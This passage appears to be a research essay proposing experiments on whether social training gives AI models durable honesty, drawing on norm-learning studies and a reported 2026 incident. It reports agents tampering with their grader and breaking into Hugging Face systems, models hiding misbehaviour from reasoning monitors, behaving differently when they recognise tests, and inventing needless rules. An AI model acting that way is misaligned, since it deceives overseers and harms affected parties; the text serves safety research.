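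This supports the moral argument only weakly. It shows that a lack of fine detail early in training can do lasting damage, but the argument depends on an early lesson surviving later training that doesn't reward it. The networks recovered from swapped labels, which are closer than blur to an early lesson about right and wrong. An ordinary pretraining corpus also contains moral material throughout, so a model trained on it never goes through a phase without any.

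Work on the timing of safety training is more relevant. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), Sam, Goyal and colleagues varied only the point at which the safety material entered pretraining. The models were often most robust when it was introduced roughly 20 to 60 per cent of the way through, after a short initial phase of safe text, and the benefits were clearest after further fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues also found that reflections throughout pretraining worked better than the same reflections at the end. So timing probably affects how long a disposition lasts, but the earliest moment isn't necessarily the best. The proposal needs a comparison between staged moral lessons and the same lessons in shuffled order, which neither study made.

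A test of early lessons must also allow for the training that follows them. In a run of 20 billion tokens, a lesson at the 10 per cent mark has 18 billion tokens after it and one at the 60 per cent mark has 8 billion, so the effect of the early lesson has more time to fade. Experimenters can compare the two fairly by testing each model 5 billion tokens after its lesson, as well as at the end of the run.

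### Removing and scrambling the sanctions

To find out what the residents' reactions contribute, the experimenters can instruct the residents never to object and to make a neutral remark of similar length instead. The courier still meets the same people and carries the same parcels. This is better than cutting the complaints out of finished transcripts, which would leave the courier apologising for no reason.

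Removing the sanctions also removes the angry talk, and that talk might affect the courier by itself. Scrambling the sanctions keeps the talk but breaks its link to conduct, by moving each objection to a randomly chosen delivery. Suppose 10 per cent of deliveries break the rule about green parcels, and each one draws an objection. After scrambling, every delivery has a 10 per cent chance of an objection, whatever the parcel's colour. If the courier still learns the rule, it can't have learned it from which deliveries drew objections.

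The courier might have learned the rule from what the residents said. "You can't take green parcels over the bridge after noon" states the rule in full, whichever delivery it follows. For this test, the residents should say something like "We don't do that here", so that the courier has to work out what they mean from its own conduct. Experimenters should also decide whether removing a sanction means removing the words, the loss of reward or both. Keeping only the loss of reward would closely resemble Tennant and colleagues' training, in which a formula determined the penalties.

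A courier that tries again after a complaint may improve just because it had another attempt. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in models that had up to ten attempts at difficult problems. On olympiad mathematics, accuracy rose by 20.7 percentage points with no feedback, by 24.7 when the models commented on their own attempts and by 36.9 with the best available teacher for each model. More than half of the improvement with a teacher would therefore have happened without one. The models' parameters did not change in this study, but the same problem can arise in training, so couriers that receive no sanctions need as many attempts as couriers that do.

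The kind of feedback a model receives can matter as much as whether it receives any. In *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026) trained small models on speech addressed to children, then trained them further with reinforcement learning. Each model's reward came from a second model that predicted one aspect of how real caregivers respond. The table shows the estimated change, in percentage points, in the probability that a generated sentence was grammatical, for models trained on 1 million words.

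| Caregiver response behind the reward | Change |
|---|---|
| Reuses the child's sentence structure | +7.7 |
| Asks for clarification (counted as a bad sign) | +5.0 |
| Shows warmth | −3.8 |
| Stays close to the child's meaning | −9.2 |

The baseline had no reinforcement learning, so comparing the rewarded models with it can't separate the effect of the feedback from that of the additional training. But the rewarded models were all trained with the same procedure and their results went in opposite directions, so the kind of feedback mattered. The models spoke differently after this training, but none of the rewards reliably improved their ability to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Similarly, a courier might become more honest in deliveries like those it trained on without learning anything general about honesty.

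In the courier experiment, "sanctions kept" covers more than one condition. Residents who ask "What happened to this parcel?" may teach something different from residents who are merely cold. The experimenters should use one style of reaction throughout or treat each style as a separate arm.

### Retelling the conversations as prose

The remaining possibility is that the town's effect comes from the content of its transcripts, whatever form that content takes. The experimenters can test this by rewriting each episode as third-person prose: "The courier told Mrs Lind that the vase was intact. She opened the box, found it in pieces and warned her neighbours." One learner trains on the transcripts and another on the prose, both by next-token prediction. Neither has acted in the town. If they turn out equally honest, the dialogue form adds nothing.

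A model that writes the prose may add judgements that nobody in the town expressed, such as "dishonestly" or "to his shame". Readers who don't know the purpose of the experiment should compare a sample of the retellings with the originals and flag any additions. The retellings will usually be shorter than the originals, so the experimenters have to choose between matching token counts and matching episodes.

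The third-person version changes the pronouns as well as removing the dialogue. Third-person reflections did little for Minder and colleagues' models, so a poor result might be due to the pronouns rather than the loss of dialogue. A further version in the first person ("I told Mrs Lind that the vase was intact") would separate the two.

Content deserves this much care because it can easily matter more than order. Feng and colleagues also trained GPT-2 on equal amounts of text from several sources, about 29 million words each. On the same grammar test, it scored 78.3 per cent with conversations with children, 78.2 with Wikipedia, 81.0 with film and television subtitles and 82.9 with a mixture of sources. *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained on speech to children with models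 trained on Wikipedia, in English, French and German, and found that speech to children gave no consistent benefit on tests of syntax. The language that children hear is therefore not especially good training text, at least for grammar. If it helps children more than it helps models, the difference must come from the child or the interaction.

### The two-by-two-by-two design

Testing each ingredient in a separate experiment could miss effects that depend on a combination. For example, acting may help only if somebody reacts. A factorial design has eight arms, one for each combination of participation (the learner's own conduct or a yoked record), order (staged or shuffled) and sanctions (kept or removed). All eight use the same objective and number of episodes. Each yoked learner trains on the record of an acting courier from the same row of the table. The figures are invented rates of honest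 reporting, in per cent.

| Order and sanctions | Own conduct | Yoked record |
|---|---|---|
| Staged, sanctions kept | 82 | 74 |
| Shuffled, sanctions kept | 80 | 73 |
| Staged, sanctions removed | 50 | 51 |
| Shuffled, sanctions removed | 48 | 50 |

Each contrast below uses all eight arms.

| Contrast | Calculation | What it estimates | Result in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | Mean of own minus mean of yoked | Benefit of training on one's own conduct | 3 |
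| Order | Mean of staged minus mean of shuffled | Benefit of a developmental sequence | 1.5 |
| Sanctions | Mean of kept minus mean of removed | Benefit of the residents' objections | 27.5 |
| Participation and sanctions | Benefit of participation with sanctions minus benefit without | Whether objections teach more when they respond to the learner's own conduct | 9 |
| Participation and order | Benefit of participation when staged minus benefit when shuffled | Whether participation matters more in a developmental sequence | 1 |
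| Order and sanctions | Benefit of order with sanctions minus benefit without | Whether a developmental sequence helps the learner use objections | 0 |

The overall benefit of participation in this example, 3 points, is misleading because acting adds 7.5 points when the residents object to bad conduct and takes away 1.5 when they don't. We should expect this pattern from Aydin and colleagues' remark about taking part, since a learner has little to gain from acting in a town where nobody reacts.

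The same figures also partly support the other side. Sanctions raise the honesty of acting couriers by 32 points on average (from 49 to 81), and that of yoked learners by 23 (from 50.5 to 73.5). So in this invented case, a learner that only receives the record of other people's reactions gets about 70 per cent of the benefit, and the experimenters could write that information down without running the town.

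Two more arms add conditions missing from the original eight. In one, the model trains on the third-person retelling. In the other, an acting courier trains on its own transcripts by next-token prediction. Each should be compared with the yoked and acting arms that share its material and training objective. If the main design uses reinforcement, the second of these arms needs a yoked partner that is also trained by next-token prediction.

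A laboratory that can't run so many arms could leave out order and run the other four combinations with shuffled episodes. It would learn nothing about developmental training, but it could still test whether the effect of participation depends on sanctions. The estimate of that interaction has twice the standard error of the estimate of participation's overall effect, so the laboratory should choose the number of training runs based on the interaction.

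## Testing norm adherence in unfamiliar situations

A courier that reports broken parcels honestly in its own town may have learned honesty, or it may have learned which reports the residents complain about. More tests in the same town can't show which it learned. The experimenters need a distribution shift, which is a difference between the training situations and the test situations. They need several kinds of shift because each exposes a different failure.

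### Kinds of shift

| Shift | Example for the courier | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| New surroundings | Parcels travel by barge in a town with a different layout | It learned a route or a form of words, not the rule |
| New norm of a known kind | Residents object to blue parcels on the ferry before dawn | It learned one rule but no general way of learning rules |
| Higher stakes | A false report earns far more points than any did in training | It keeps the rule only below a certain price |
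| Absent observers | The customer has moved abroad and nobody will open the parcel | It learned to avoid complaints |
| Misleading company | The other couriers report smashed parcels as intact | It does what those around it do |

A courier that can't work out the ferry rule may still be honest, so failure with a new norm is evidence of a weak ability to learn norms, not of bad values. The other shifts test whether it still follows what it has already learned.

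Each shift also needs a version without conflict. If the courier can't deliver an intact parcel by barge, its reports about broken ones are weak evidence of whether it follows the rule. The score should require both completing the delivery and following the rule, because otherwise a courier could pass by never leaving the depot.

The test situation has to be equally new to both arms. If the text arm's documents include a story about a barge, but the social arm's training included only a bridge, then a test set on a barge is new only to the social arm. The experimenters can search the documents and the town's transcripts for every feature the test will introduce, and remove it from both.

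Researchers should also decide beforehand whether to compare losses in percentage points or as a share of the original score. For example, honest reporting might fall from 80 to 60 per cent in the social arm and from 60 to 45 per cent in the text arm. The social arm has lost more points (20 against 15), but each arm has lost a quarter of its original score. Someone who chose the measure after seeing the results could claim either that social training generalises worse or that it generalises equally well.

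### Learning a hidden norm in NormGym

The most thorough test of new surroundings so far is *NormGym*, a simulated world of squares on a grid. A newcomer enters a café with two goals, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. Between six and ten agents are present, and they enforce a norm that nobody states. The developers wrote 50 arbitrary norms in four families:

- Access norms (12) restrict where an agent may go, for instance by ruling out the left-hand door.
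- Procedure norms (11) restrict how or when it may move, for instance only on even-numbered turns.
- Coordination norms (16) set the shape of the queue, such as a zigzag.
- Allocation norms (11) divide up seats, doors or space, for instance by giving each shirt colour its own exit.

Nothing physically prevents a violation. An agent that breaks the norm loses 20 points and gets a red cross that everyone can see for one step. Reaching a goal earns 10 points, so a single violation cancels the reward for both goals. All the agents except the newcomer are scripted, and at least one of them ignores the norm so that the newcomer can see others receive crosses.

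The newcomer spends 200 steps in the café and writes down its best guess at the norm after each one. Its final guess stays fixed during the tests, which consist of three episodes per norm in the same café with new starting positions and three in another setting, such as a library or a bank. The developers arranged every episode so that the shortest route breaks the norm, which means the newcomer can't comply by accident. Joint success requires reaching both goals without any violations. The table gives percentages for the café first and the new setting second.

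| Newcomer | Joint success | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3 / 51.3 | 95.7 / 96.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0 / 40.7 | 86.3 / 83.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0 / 16.7 | 90.3 / 87.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7 / 88.7 | 99.7 / 97.0 |
| Best human on each norm | 88.0 / 88.0 | 100 / 100 |
| Network trained from scratch, simpler design | 8.0 / 2.0 | 10.7 / 3.0 |
| Network trained from scratch, image-processing design | 12.7 / 2.0 | 16.0 / 11.3 |

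Four smaller language models had joint success of 4 per cent or less. For the human figure, fifty people each tried two norms from a random set of 25, so about four people attempted each norm, and only the best result counted. The figure shows that people can solve the tasks, but the average person may do much worse.

Claude Opus 5's success rate fell by only 4 percentage points in the new setting, a difference of 6 episodes out of 150 that could be chance. We would expect a small drop if the model represents the norm as a sentence, since "leave by the left-hand door" applies as well in a library as in a café. Differences between kinds of norm were much larger. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 67 per cent of café episodes with queueing norms, compared with 21 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but GPT-5.6 Sol did better on allocation norms, by 48 per cent to 30. A test with a single invented norm could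 therefore have ranked either model first, depending on the norm chosen.

### Not knowing and not complying

A newcomer that leaves by the wrong door may not have worked out the norm, or may know it and break it anyway. To separate these explanations, the developers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm in plain words and repeated the café tests. Its failure rate fell from 56 per cent to 9.3 per cent, so about five in six of its failures came from not knowing the norm. It reached its goals in nearly all of the repeated tests, so almost all the remaining failures were violations of a norm it had been told. Some were probably accidental, since a norm about every third turn requires careful counting. A scripted planner with the norm built in succeeded every time, so all the tasks were possible.

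Couriers in both arms should also be tested after being told the norm. If the text-trained courier then stops carrying green parcels over the bridge, it had failed to learn the norm from its documents. If it still carries them, it knows the norm but doesn't hold it. Compliance after being told is weaker evidence that a courier holds the norm, because it may simply be following an instruction. This result should therefore help explain a failure in the main test, but never replace the main score.

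### Why models learned from their own violations

The developers also tracked how each model's written guess changed after different events. Guesses improved most after the model's own violations, less after it saw another agent get a red cross, and hardly at all after it saw others comply. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol decided that agents had to stay more than six squares away from anyone in a different-coloured shirt. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 moves that contradicted this without penalty, but the model dropped the idea only when one of its own moves received a red cross. Human participants reported relying mainly on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

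One reason may be that a learner acts on its own guess, so a penalty shows directly that the guess was wrong, whereas other agents' moves test the guess only if the learner thinks to compare them with it. The set-up probably contributed too, because the prompt told the model in words when it had received a cross but showed other agents' crosses only in the picture. The model's memory also kept a list of up to five of its own older violations, but no such list for other agents. A fair test of learning from others would record both kinds of violation in the same way.

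This finding matters for the dispute about social experience. If models do learn more from their own mistakes, a courier that acts in the town should learn more than a yoked courier that receives the first one's record. But the finding is about what a model infers from the text and images in its context, and training might work differently.

Even the best model, Claude Opus 5, often guessed four or more rules for a single norm, and it invented 43 per cent of its rules, such as areas to keep out of. According to GPT-5.6 Sol, which judged all the guesses, accuracy rose during the first 50 steps and then levelled off, although the models continued to commit violations. A courier that invents rules could look very obedient, for example by refusing to take any parcel over the bridge after noon. The tests should therefore include brown parcels and count each unnecessary refusal.

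### Learning in context and learning in the weights

The language models' parameters did not change during the 200 steps. During the tests, each model had the norm only as a note in its prompt, and would have lost it if the note had been deleted. The main results therefore measure how well a model learns norms in context, from material in its current input, and not whether training has fixed a value in its weights. A model could do well in *NormGym* without having any values, and one with excellent values could do poorly because it is slow to notice conventions such as where people queue.

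The networks trained from scratch are a closer test of what training puts into the weights. Each was a small network trained on a single norm for a million steps in the café. In new settings, joint success was only 2 per cent. However, these networks seldom finished the task even in the café, because they had learned from the penalties to stand still. They waited on about 55 per cent of steps, and in a fifth of episodes they did nothing else. Networks trained without penalties for violations or collisions reached nearly all their goals in the café, but only 24 to 34 per cent of them elsewhere. Because the networks navigated new settings poorly whatever the norm, their results are weak evidence about whether a norm learned from sanctions can transfer. They do show that counting violations alone would be misleading, since a network can avoid violations by standing still.

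Fine-tuning also changes a language model's weights, and the developers tried it with Qwen3-VL, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. They split the norms into 33 for training and 17 for testing and trained a separate copy of the model for each family of norms, so every test used a new norm from a familiar family. They used reinforcement learning on snapshots from earlier episodes, and a program checked the model's answers. The table shows joint success in the café with the held-out norms.

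| Training exercise | Joint success, per cent |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0 |
| Pick the norm from a list | 3.9 |
| Choose a permitted and efficient move | 2.0 |
| Judge whether another agent's move breaks the norm | 0.0 |
| Choose moves and judge others' moves | 13.7 |

The 13.7 per cent figure represents 7 successes in 51 episodes, three for each of 17 norms, with one training run per family. Results on the exercises themselves were much better. Training on judgement alone raised accuracy at judging other agents' moves from 53 to 80 per cent, yet joint success remained at zero. This model still reached only 23.5 per cent of its goals, the same as before training, so its failure may reflect an inability to cross the room rather than another case of knowing a norm without holding it. The combined exercise raised the share of goals reached to 44 per cent, so some of its gain in joint success probably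 came from better navigation.

The courier experiment can measure the two kinds of learning separately. In the first test, the courier starts with an empty context in its usual kind of town, so any rule it follows must come from its weights. In the second, it enters a town with an unknown rule and has 200 steps to work it out. If the social arm did better only in the second test, that would mean social training had taught the courier to learn from other people's reactions, which is useful but isn't the same as giving it a value.

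### Copying what nobody enforces

A newcomer that sees everyone sign their messages with a star may do the same, whether or not anyone cares. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can distinguish an enforced norm from a habit. The newcomer was a small Gemma model that discussed difficult exam questions with two stronger agents. Those agents shared their reasoning only if the newcomer's message followed a hidden norm, such as including a lightning-bolt symbol or writing "brimble" instead of "because". Otherwise they replied "No response."

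A newcomer that only remembered its last ten discussions hardly ever learned the norm. Wynn and colleagues therefore gave it a helper, a second language model that studied the transcripts and edited each message before the newcomer sent it. This worked much better for some norms than for others, often for reasons that had little to do with the rule. With one helper, the newcomer began its messages with the invented word "gramblix" 62 per cent of the time when the norm required it, but used "zorbax" only 1.6 per cent of the time when that was the required word. Experimenters should use several versions of the green-parcel rule, because if they compare two arms on one invented norm, they could easily mistake a difference like this for an effect of training.

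A test can control for copying by giving the other agents personal habits that carry no sanction. One might keep using the word "side" and the other might add stars, while the community enforces only the lightning bolt. Wynn and colleagues scored the copying of habits separately from compliance with the norm. Newcomers that followed the norm more often also copied more of the habits, and many copied habits more often than they followed the norm. Helpers that compared successful messages with rejected ones reduced the copying but did not eliminate it. One helper correctly identified the lightning bolt as compulsory, but listed the star, "side" and the nonsense word "velmish" as equally compulsory.

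If a newcomer doesn't know which feature earns a reply, copying all of them is a safe choice as long as it has no drawback. Wynn and colleagues therefore added a drawback by limiting messages to 200 words and giving the other agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. Children copy pointless actions less when copying has a drawback. The newcomers' answers and their compliance with the norm both deteriorated sharply, by more than half with the strongest helper, which Wynn and colleagues attribute to continued copying. Testing a group with the word limit but no long-winded habits would show how much of the decline comes from the limit itself.

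*NormGym* includes a similar control, with more encouraging results. The developers took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still scored perfectly on six norms and never mistook the habit for the norm. It did worse on the other two, which were about forbidden doors, in one case because it took the pauses as a sign of queueing. This was a stronger model, it had already mastered the norms, and a red cross marks the offending move far more clearly than "No response." Whether a model copies indiscriminately may therefore depend on how clear the sanctions are. If so, a town where residents only turn cold will be a harder test than one where they object aloud.

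In the courier's town, the other couriers could end every report with "Safe roads", a phrase no resident ever mentions. Copying the phrase does no harm if the courier still reports breakages honestly. The experimenters can then place it among couriers who lie about smashed parcels and don't get caught. If it copies both the phrase and the lies, it may have been honest earlier because it was imitating honest colleagues. If it copies only the phrase, it treats honesty differently from a local habit, which is better evidence of a value than honest reporting among honest couriers.

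### Raising the reward for breaking the rule

Brennan and colleagues model an agent that chooses between its task and a rule of conduct. For example, an assistant may have to choose between sending a confidential document that somebody urgently wants and withholding it. They use this model to propose a test of how much the agent will sacrifice on its task to follow the rule.

The model follows a population of copies of one agent. In each generation, all copies face the same situation, and the environment rewards either the task or the conduct action. Copies that chose the rewarded action each produce m new copies, and the rest produce none. If a share f of the copies chooses the task, and the environment rewards the task with probability p, the population's long-run growth rate is

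G(f) = log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f),

which is highest when f = p. Suppose the environment rewards the task 80 per cent of the time. A single copy does best by always choosing the task. But if every copy does that, the whole population dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct. Sending 80 per cent of copies to the task and 20 per cent to conduct gives the fastest growth, although an individual copy then earns a reward only 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). For a rule without exceptions, p is zero and no copy should ever choose the task.

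This formula doesn't include the amount at stake, so that amount doesn't affect an agent that has only counted how often each action earned a reward. It does affect an agent with fixed weights for task and conduct. Brennan and colleagues use this difference to test agents without looking inside them. The tester holds the rule and the agent's history fixed, raises the value of the task step by step beyond anything in training, and plots how often the agent breaks the rule. A rising curve means that the agent becomes more likely to break the rule as the task becomes more valuable.

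Brennan and colleagues applied the test to simple learners and small neural networks trained in a simulated environment. Task and conduct stakes each ranged from 0.25 to 3, which gave 144 situations. When the conduct stakes were below 2, the environment rewarded doing the task more often as the task stakes rose. When they were 2 or higher, it never rewarded doing the task. After 20,000 rounds of training, the researchers set the conduct stakes at 2.5, where the rule has no exceptions, and raised the task stakes to 6, twice the training maximum. The table shows results averaged over five runs.

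| Learner | Probability of breaking the rule at task stakes of 6 |
|---|---|
| Formula that weighs task against conduct | 0.999 |
| Separate count of rewards for each situation | 0.50 |
| Average over similar situations | 0.12 |
| Network predicting the rewarded action, trained on the newest round only | 0.08 |
| Network predicting the rewarded action, trained on its whole history | 0.09 |
| Reward-maximising network, trained on the newest round only | 0.83 |
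| Reward-maximising network, trained on its whole history | 0.69 |

The count of rewards is unaffected by the stakes, but it has no entry for the new situation, so it falls back on its starting guess of 0.5. A flat curve can therefore mean either that an agent keeps to the norm whatever the stakes or that it is guessing, and the two can be distinguished only by the height of the curve.

The result for the reward-maximising networks is more troubling because they kept the rule every time inside the training range, where the predicting networks were slightly less reliable. An experimenter who tested only stakes in that range would have chosen the reward-maximising networks, which broke the rule in most cases outside it. Both kinds of network received the same information but had different training objectives. The predicting networks learned to estimate how often each action earns a reward,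 while the reward-maximising networks learned to repeat whatever had earned one.

The difference probably arose because all the networks saw many situations in which a more valuable task was the right choice, and the reward-maximising ones extended that pattern into the region where it didn't apply. Larger rewards can't explain it, since a correct choice earned the same reward whatever the stakes, which the networks received only as two input numbers. Explicitly labelling the region may not prevent this error. When Brennan and colleagues gave a predicting network an extra input that marked the region where the rule has no exceptions, its probability of breaking the rule rose from 0.08 to 0.43.

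These networks are tiny, and a language model might not extrapolate in the same way. But the result is another reason to use the same training objective in both arms, since the objective alone could make the social arm's honesty fail at high stakes. Training a network on its newest round rather than its whole history made less difference here than it did to how well the behaviour survived later training.

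In the courier test, the experimenters could limit the gain from a false report to 100 points during training, then offer gains of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 points during testing. Training should also include some intact parcels worth 10,000 points, so that the courier knows what large sums are and has reason to pursue them. The only new element in the test is then that a lie can earn a large sum. Without those parcels, a courier might stay honest at 10,000 points because it has not learned what that many points are worth, or because such an unusual offer looks like a test.

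### Absent observers and recognised tests

*NormGym* can't show whether agents follow norms when violations would go undetected, because every violation there brings an immediate public penalty. To test this with the courier, experimenters can present the same broken parcel in two scenarios. In one, the customer will open it that evening. In the other, the customer has emigrated, the parcel is going to a sealed warehouse, and the firm keeps no record. If honest reports fall from 80 to 40 per cent, half of the courier's honest reports depended on the prospect of discovery. For this test to work, residents must complain during training only about lies they could detect. If they complain about every lie, the courier has no reason to believe that a lie can go undiscovered.

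More seriously, the courier may believe the experimenters are watching, regardless of the story. A model that recognises a test may behave as it thinks the testers want, and its score will then not predict its conduct elsewhere. The final prompt in *NormGym* makes recognition unavoidable because it states that the model is in "test mode" and that its goal is to comply with the norm it has learned. This wording is reasonable in a test of ability but would invalidate a test of values.

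In the summer of 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were working on cybersecurity tasks in an evaluation, and roughly 700 of them helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some agents refused or held back. Brennan and colleagues cite an independent investigation which found that much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. The episode shows that a model under evaluation may treat the grader as part of the problem to solve, though it doesn't establish that the agents would have behaved differently in ordinary work.

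The simplest way to detect whether a model recognises a test is to read its written reasoning for remarks such as "this is probably a test". The absence of such remarks proves little, especially after training that punished them. Brennan and colleagues mention a 2025 experiment that penalised misbehaviour visible in models' reasoning. Under strong enough pressure, the models kept misbehaving but hid it. Experimenters who want to rely on the reasoning should therefore leave it out of the training reward in every arm.

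Another method is to show a separate copy of the courier model a mixture of test days and ordinary working days and ask which are tests. If the copy labels 60 per cent of the test days and 58 per cent of the ordinary days as tests, it can't tell them apart. Rates of 90 and 20 per cent would mean that it can usually recognise a test. The questions should not go to the courier itself during its rounds, because they would make it suspect a test.

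Neither method shows whether recognising a test changes a courier's behaviour. Experimenters can find out by running the same scenario with a sentence that suggests a test, with one that suggests routine work, and with neither. Suppose the social arm reports honestly in 95 per cent of cases when it has reason to suspect a test and in 70 per cent when it doesn't, while the text arm reports honestly in 75 and 73 per cent. The social arm would then score higher on any test its couriers recognised, even though it was slightly less honest in everyday work. Comparing the episodes in which a courier happened to mention a test with the rest is less informative, because the obvious tests may differ from the others in many ways.

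Hiding the test is easier in a simulated town than in most evaluations, because the experimenters can scatter the test parcels among hundreds of ordinary deliveries with the same style of instructions and the same residents. But a courier trained on documents enters the town for the first time at the test, while the social arm already knows it. The unfamiliarity alone may make the document-trained courier suspicious and more careful. Both arms should therefore first make some deliveries in a neutral town, where no parcel breaks and nobody objects to anything.

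## Testing whether the disposition survives later training

Developers usually keep training a model after it behaves well. They teach it to write code, follow longer instructions or work faster, and little of that training rewards honesty. A courier that reports every broken parcel may lose the habit while it is being trained in route planning. The durability hypothesis predicts that a courier trained among the residents will stay honest longer than one trained on documents. To test this, the experimenters need to give every arm the same second phase of training and measure honesty repeatedly throughout it.

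### The procedure

1. Train each arm until it reports about 90 per cent of broken parcels honestly, and save the model at that point.
2. Test the saved models again on new deliveries. A checkpoint that someone picked for its high score may just have been lucky, and its next score will then be lower.
3. Give every arm the same later training, with the same examples in the same order, the same learning rate and the same number of updates.
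4. Save copies along the way, closely spaced at first, and test the copies so that the tests don't train the model.
5. Compare the whole curves, using a summary measure fixed before the later training begins.

A control model with no special training in honesty should also go through the later phase, because later training can change a score without changing the underlying value, as Brazilek and Tidmarsh's compassion scores showed. The control also provides a baseline. If the score of a model trained in honesty falls to the control's level, the model has lost all the measured gain from that training.

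The figures below are invented rates of honest reporting, in per cent.

| Updates of later training | Social arm | Text arm | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 90 | 35 |
| 30 | 88 | 80 | 36 |
| 100 | 84 | 71 | 34 |
| 300 | 70 | 66 | 35 |
| 1,000 | 48 | 62 | 36 |
| 3,000 | 35 | 60 | 35 |

The social arm leads the text arm by 13 points after 100 updates but trails it by 14 after 1,000, so a single measurement could favor either one. By the end, the social arm is no more honest than the control, while the text arm keeps 25 points of its original 55-point lead over the control. A developer who planned only brief fine-tuning would still prefer the social arm. Experimenters could reasonably summarize the results by reporting each arm's average honesty over the whole period and the number of updates after which it has lost half its lead over the control. The average depends heavily on how long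 the later phase lasts, so they should also fix its length in advance.

### How a false winner can arise

Suppose the experimenters skip the first step, so the social arm starts at 99 per cent honest reports and the text arm at 70. Later training then lowers the log-odds of an honest report (the logarithm of the ratio of honest to dishonest reports) by 1.5 in both arms. The social arm falls 3 points to 96 per cent, and the text arm falls 36 points to 34 per cent. The social arm looks far more durable only because the same change in log-odds produces a smaller change in percentage points when the starting percentage is close to 100.

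For the same reason, the arms should not both start at 100 per cent. If two couriers never lie in the test, one may still be much closer to lying than the other, and the test can't detect this. If both arms score near 100, the experimenters can make the test harder, for example by raising the gain from a false report, until the scores fall to about 90.

Matching the arms on conduct usually means taking an earlier checkpoint from the faster learner, which leaves it with less relevant training. This matters because a difference in the amount of training can affect how long the disposition lasts, even in agents that behave the same. If the experimenters can't match both conduct and the amount of training, they should run two comparisons, one matched on each, and check whether the disposition survives better in the same arm both times.

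One arm's disposition can also seem more durable because that arm learned less from the later phase. For example, if the later training teaches route planning, the text arm might shorten its routes by 20 per cent after 1,000 updates and the social arm by only 2 per cent. The social arm may then have kept its honesty because the training barely changed it. Plotting honesty against route length, as well as against the number of updates, allows a fairer comparison at a point where both arms have shortened their routes by the same amount, such as 10 per cent. If the social arm never shortens its routes that much, the result provides little evidence about durability.

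Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because each learner produces its own training data. Suppose the later training rewards false reports. Over 1,000 cases of broken parcels, an arm that lies in 10 per cent of them collects 100 such rewards, while an arm that lies in 1 per cent collects only 10. The second arm stays more honest partly because its lies are rewarded less often. That protection is useful to a developer, but it comes from the low starting rate of lying, and a text-trained courier that started at the same rate would have it too. Experimenters can remove this effect by training both arms on the same fixed set of examples, and should in any case record how many rewarded violations each arm experienced.

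### Benign training and training that rewards violations

Benign later training is unrelated to the value. The courier might practise route planning, arithmetic or programming, or deliver parcels that always arrive intact. Any loss of honesty is then a side effect, perhaps because the updates disturb whatever produced the honest reports. Training that rewards violations directly undermines the value. For example, an automatic scorer that never checks the contents could give the courier a point for every parcel it reports as intact.

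Benign training and training that rewards violations need separate curves, since a value may survive one and not the other. Most developers will want to know about benign training, which every deployed model undergoes. Training that rewards violations tests how much pressure the disposition can bear, and it also happens by accident whenever a scorer checks that a task is finished but ignores how. Experimenters can do this kind of training without dangerous material by using a scorer that ignores the simulated town's rule. The results are also easier to interpret because the experimenters know exactly how often the scorer rewarded a violation.

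### Reversal comes late and the first violation early

Brennan and colleagues calculated how long good conduct should last under pressure of this second kind. Suppose that their agent, which chooses actions in proportion to their past rewards, has met a situation n times, that keeping the rule earned the reward every time, and that it then enters a phase that rewards only the task. After k exposures in this new phase, it breaks the rule with probability

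(1 + k) / (2 + n + k),

if it began with no preference. This reaches one half when k equals n, a point they call reversal. An agent with 100 good lessons behind it therefore reverses after 100 contrary ones.

Violations begin much sooner. While k is small compared with n, the chance of a violation at the k-th contrary exposure is roughly k/n. These chances accumulate, and the probability of getting through k exposures without any violation is about e^(−k²/2n). It falls to one half when

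k = √(2n ln 2),

which is about 12 for an agent with 100 good lessons. The table compares this agent, which remembers everything, with a forgetful one that moves a tenth of the way toward the latest outcome after each exposure.

| Learner | Rewarded good conduct | Contrary exposures until reversal | First violation likely after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembers everything | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Remembers everything | 100 | 100 | 12 |
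| Remembers everything | 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |
| Forgetful | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Forgetful | Unlimited | 7 | 5 |

For the agent with a full memory, reversal takes a hundred times as long after a hundred times as much good training, but the first violation takes less than ten times as long to appear. For the forgetful agent, more good training soon stops making a difference, and the limit on its effect depends only on how fast the agent forgets.

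These figures assume that somebody checks one decision at each exposure. A company may run thousands of copies of a model, and the first violation by any of them counts. With 100 copies, the waiting time shrinks by a factor of about ten, so even if the agent has had 1,000 good lessons, at least one copy will probably commit a violation within 4 exposures.

An experiment that reported only reversal could therefore miss the part of the curve that matters most for safety. Capturing that part needs many measurements near the start of the later training phase, each with many test deliveries. If a courier lies about one in every 100 broken parcels, a test with 100 broken parcels has only a 63 per cent chance of catching a lie. With 300, the chance rises to 95 per cent.

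### Replay of old data

The agent in this calculation keeps a perfect tally, but a neural network records its past only in its parameters, and each update can overwrite them. Developers can compensate with replay, which means storing old training data and mixing it into the new. Brennan and colleagues tested how much difference replay makes in small networks with two layers of 32 units.

The networks first encountered each situation about 139 times in an environment with a strict rule for some situations, then about 21 times in one that rewarded only the task. Some trained only on the newest observation, while others trained on batches drawn from their whole history. All used the same batch size and number of updates, so they differed only in how old the data in their batches could be. The table shows how often they broke the strict rule by the end, averaged over five runs.

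| Learner | Probability of breaking the rule |
|---|---|
| Exact tally of rewards | 0.13 |
| Network predicting the rewarded action, whole history | 0.12 |
| Network predicting the rewarded action, newest observation only | Above 0.99 |
| Reward-maximising network, whole history | Below 0.001 |
| Reward-maximising network, newest observation only | 1.0 |

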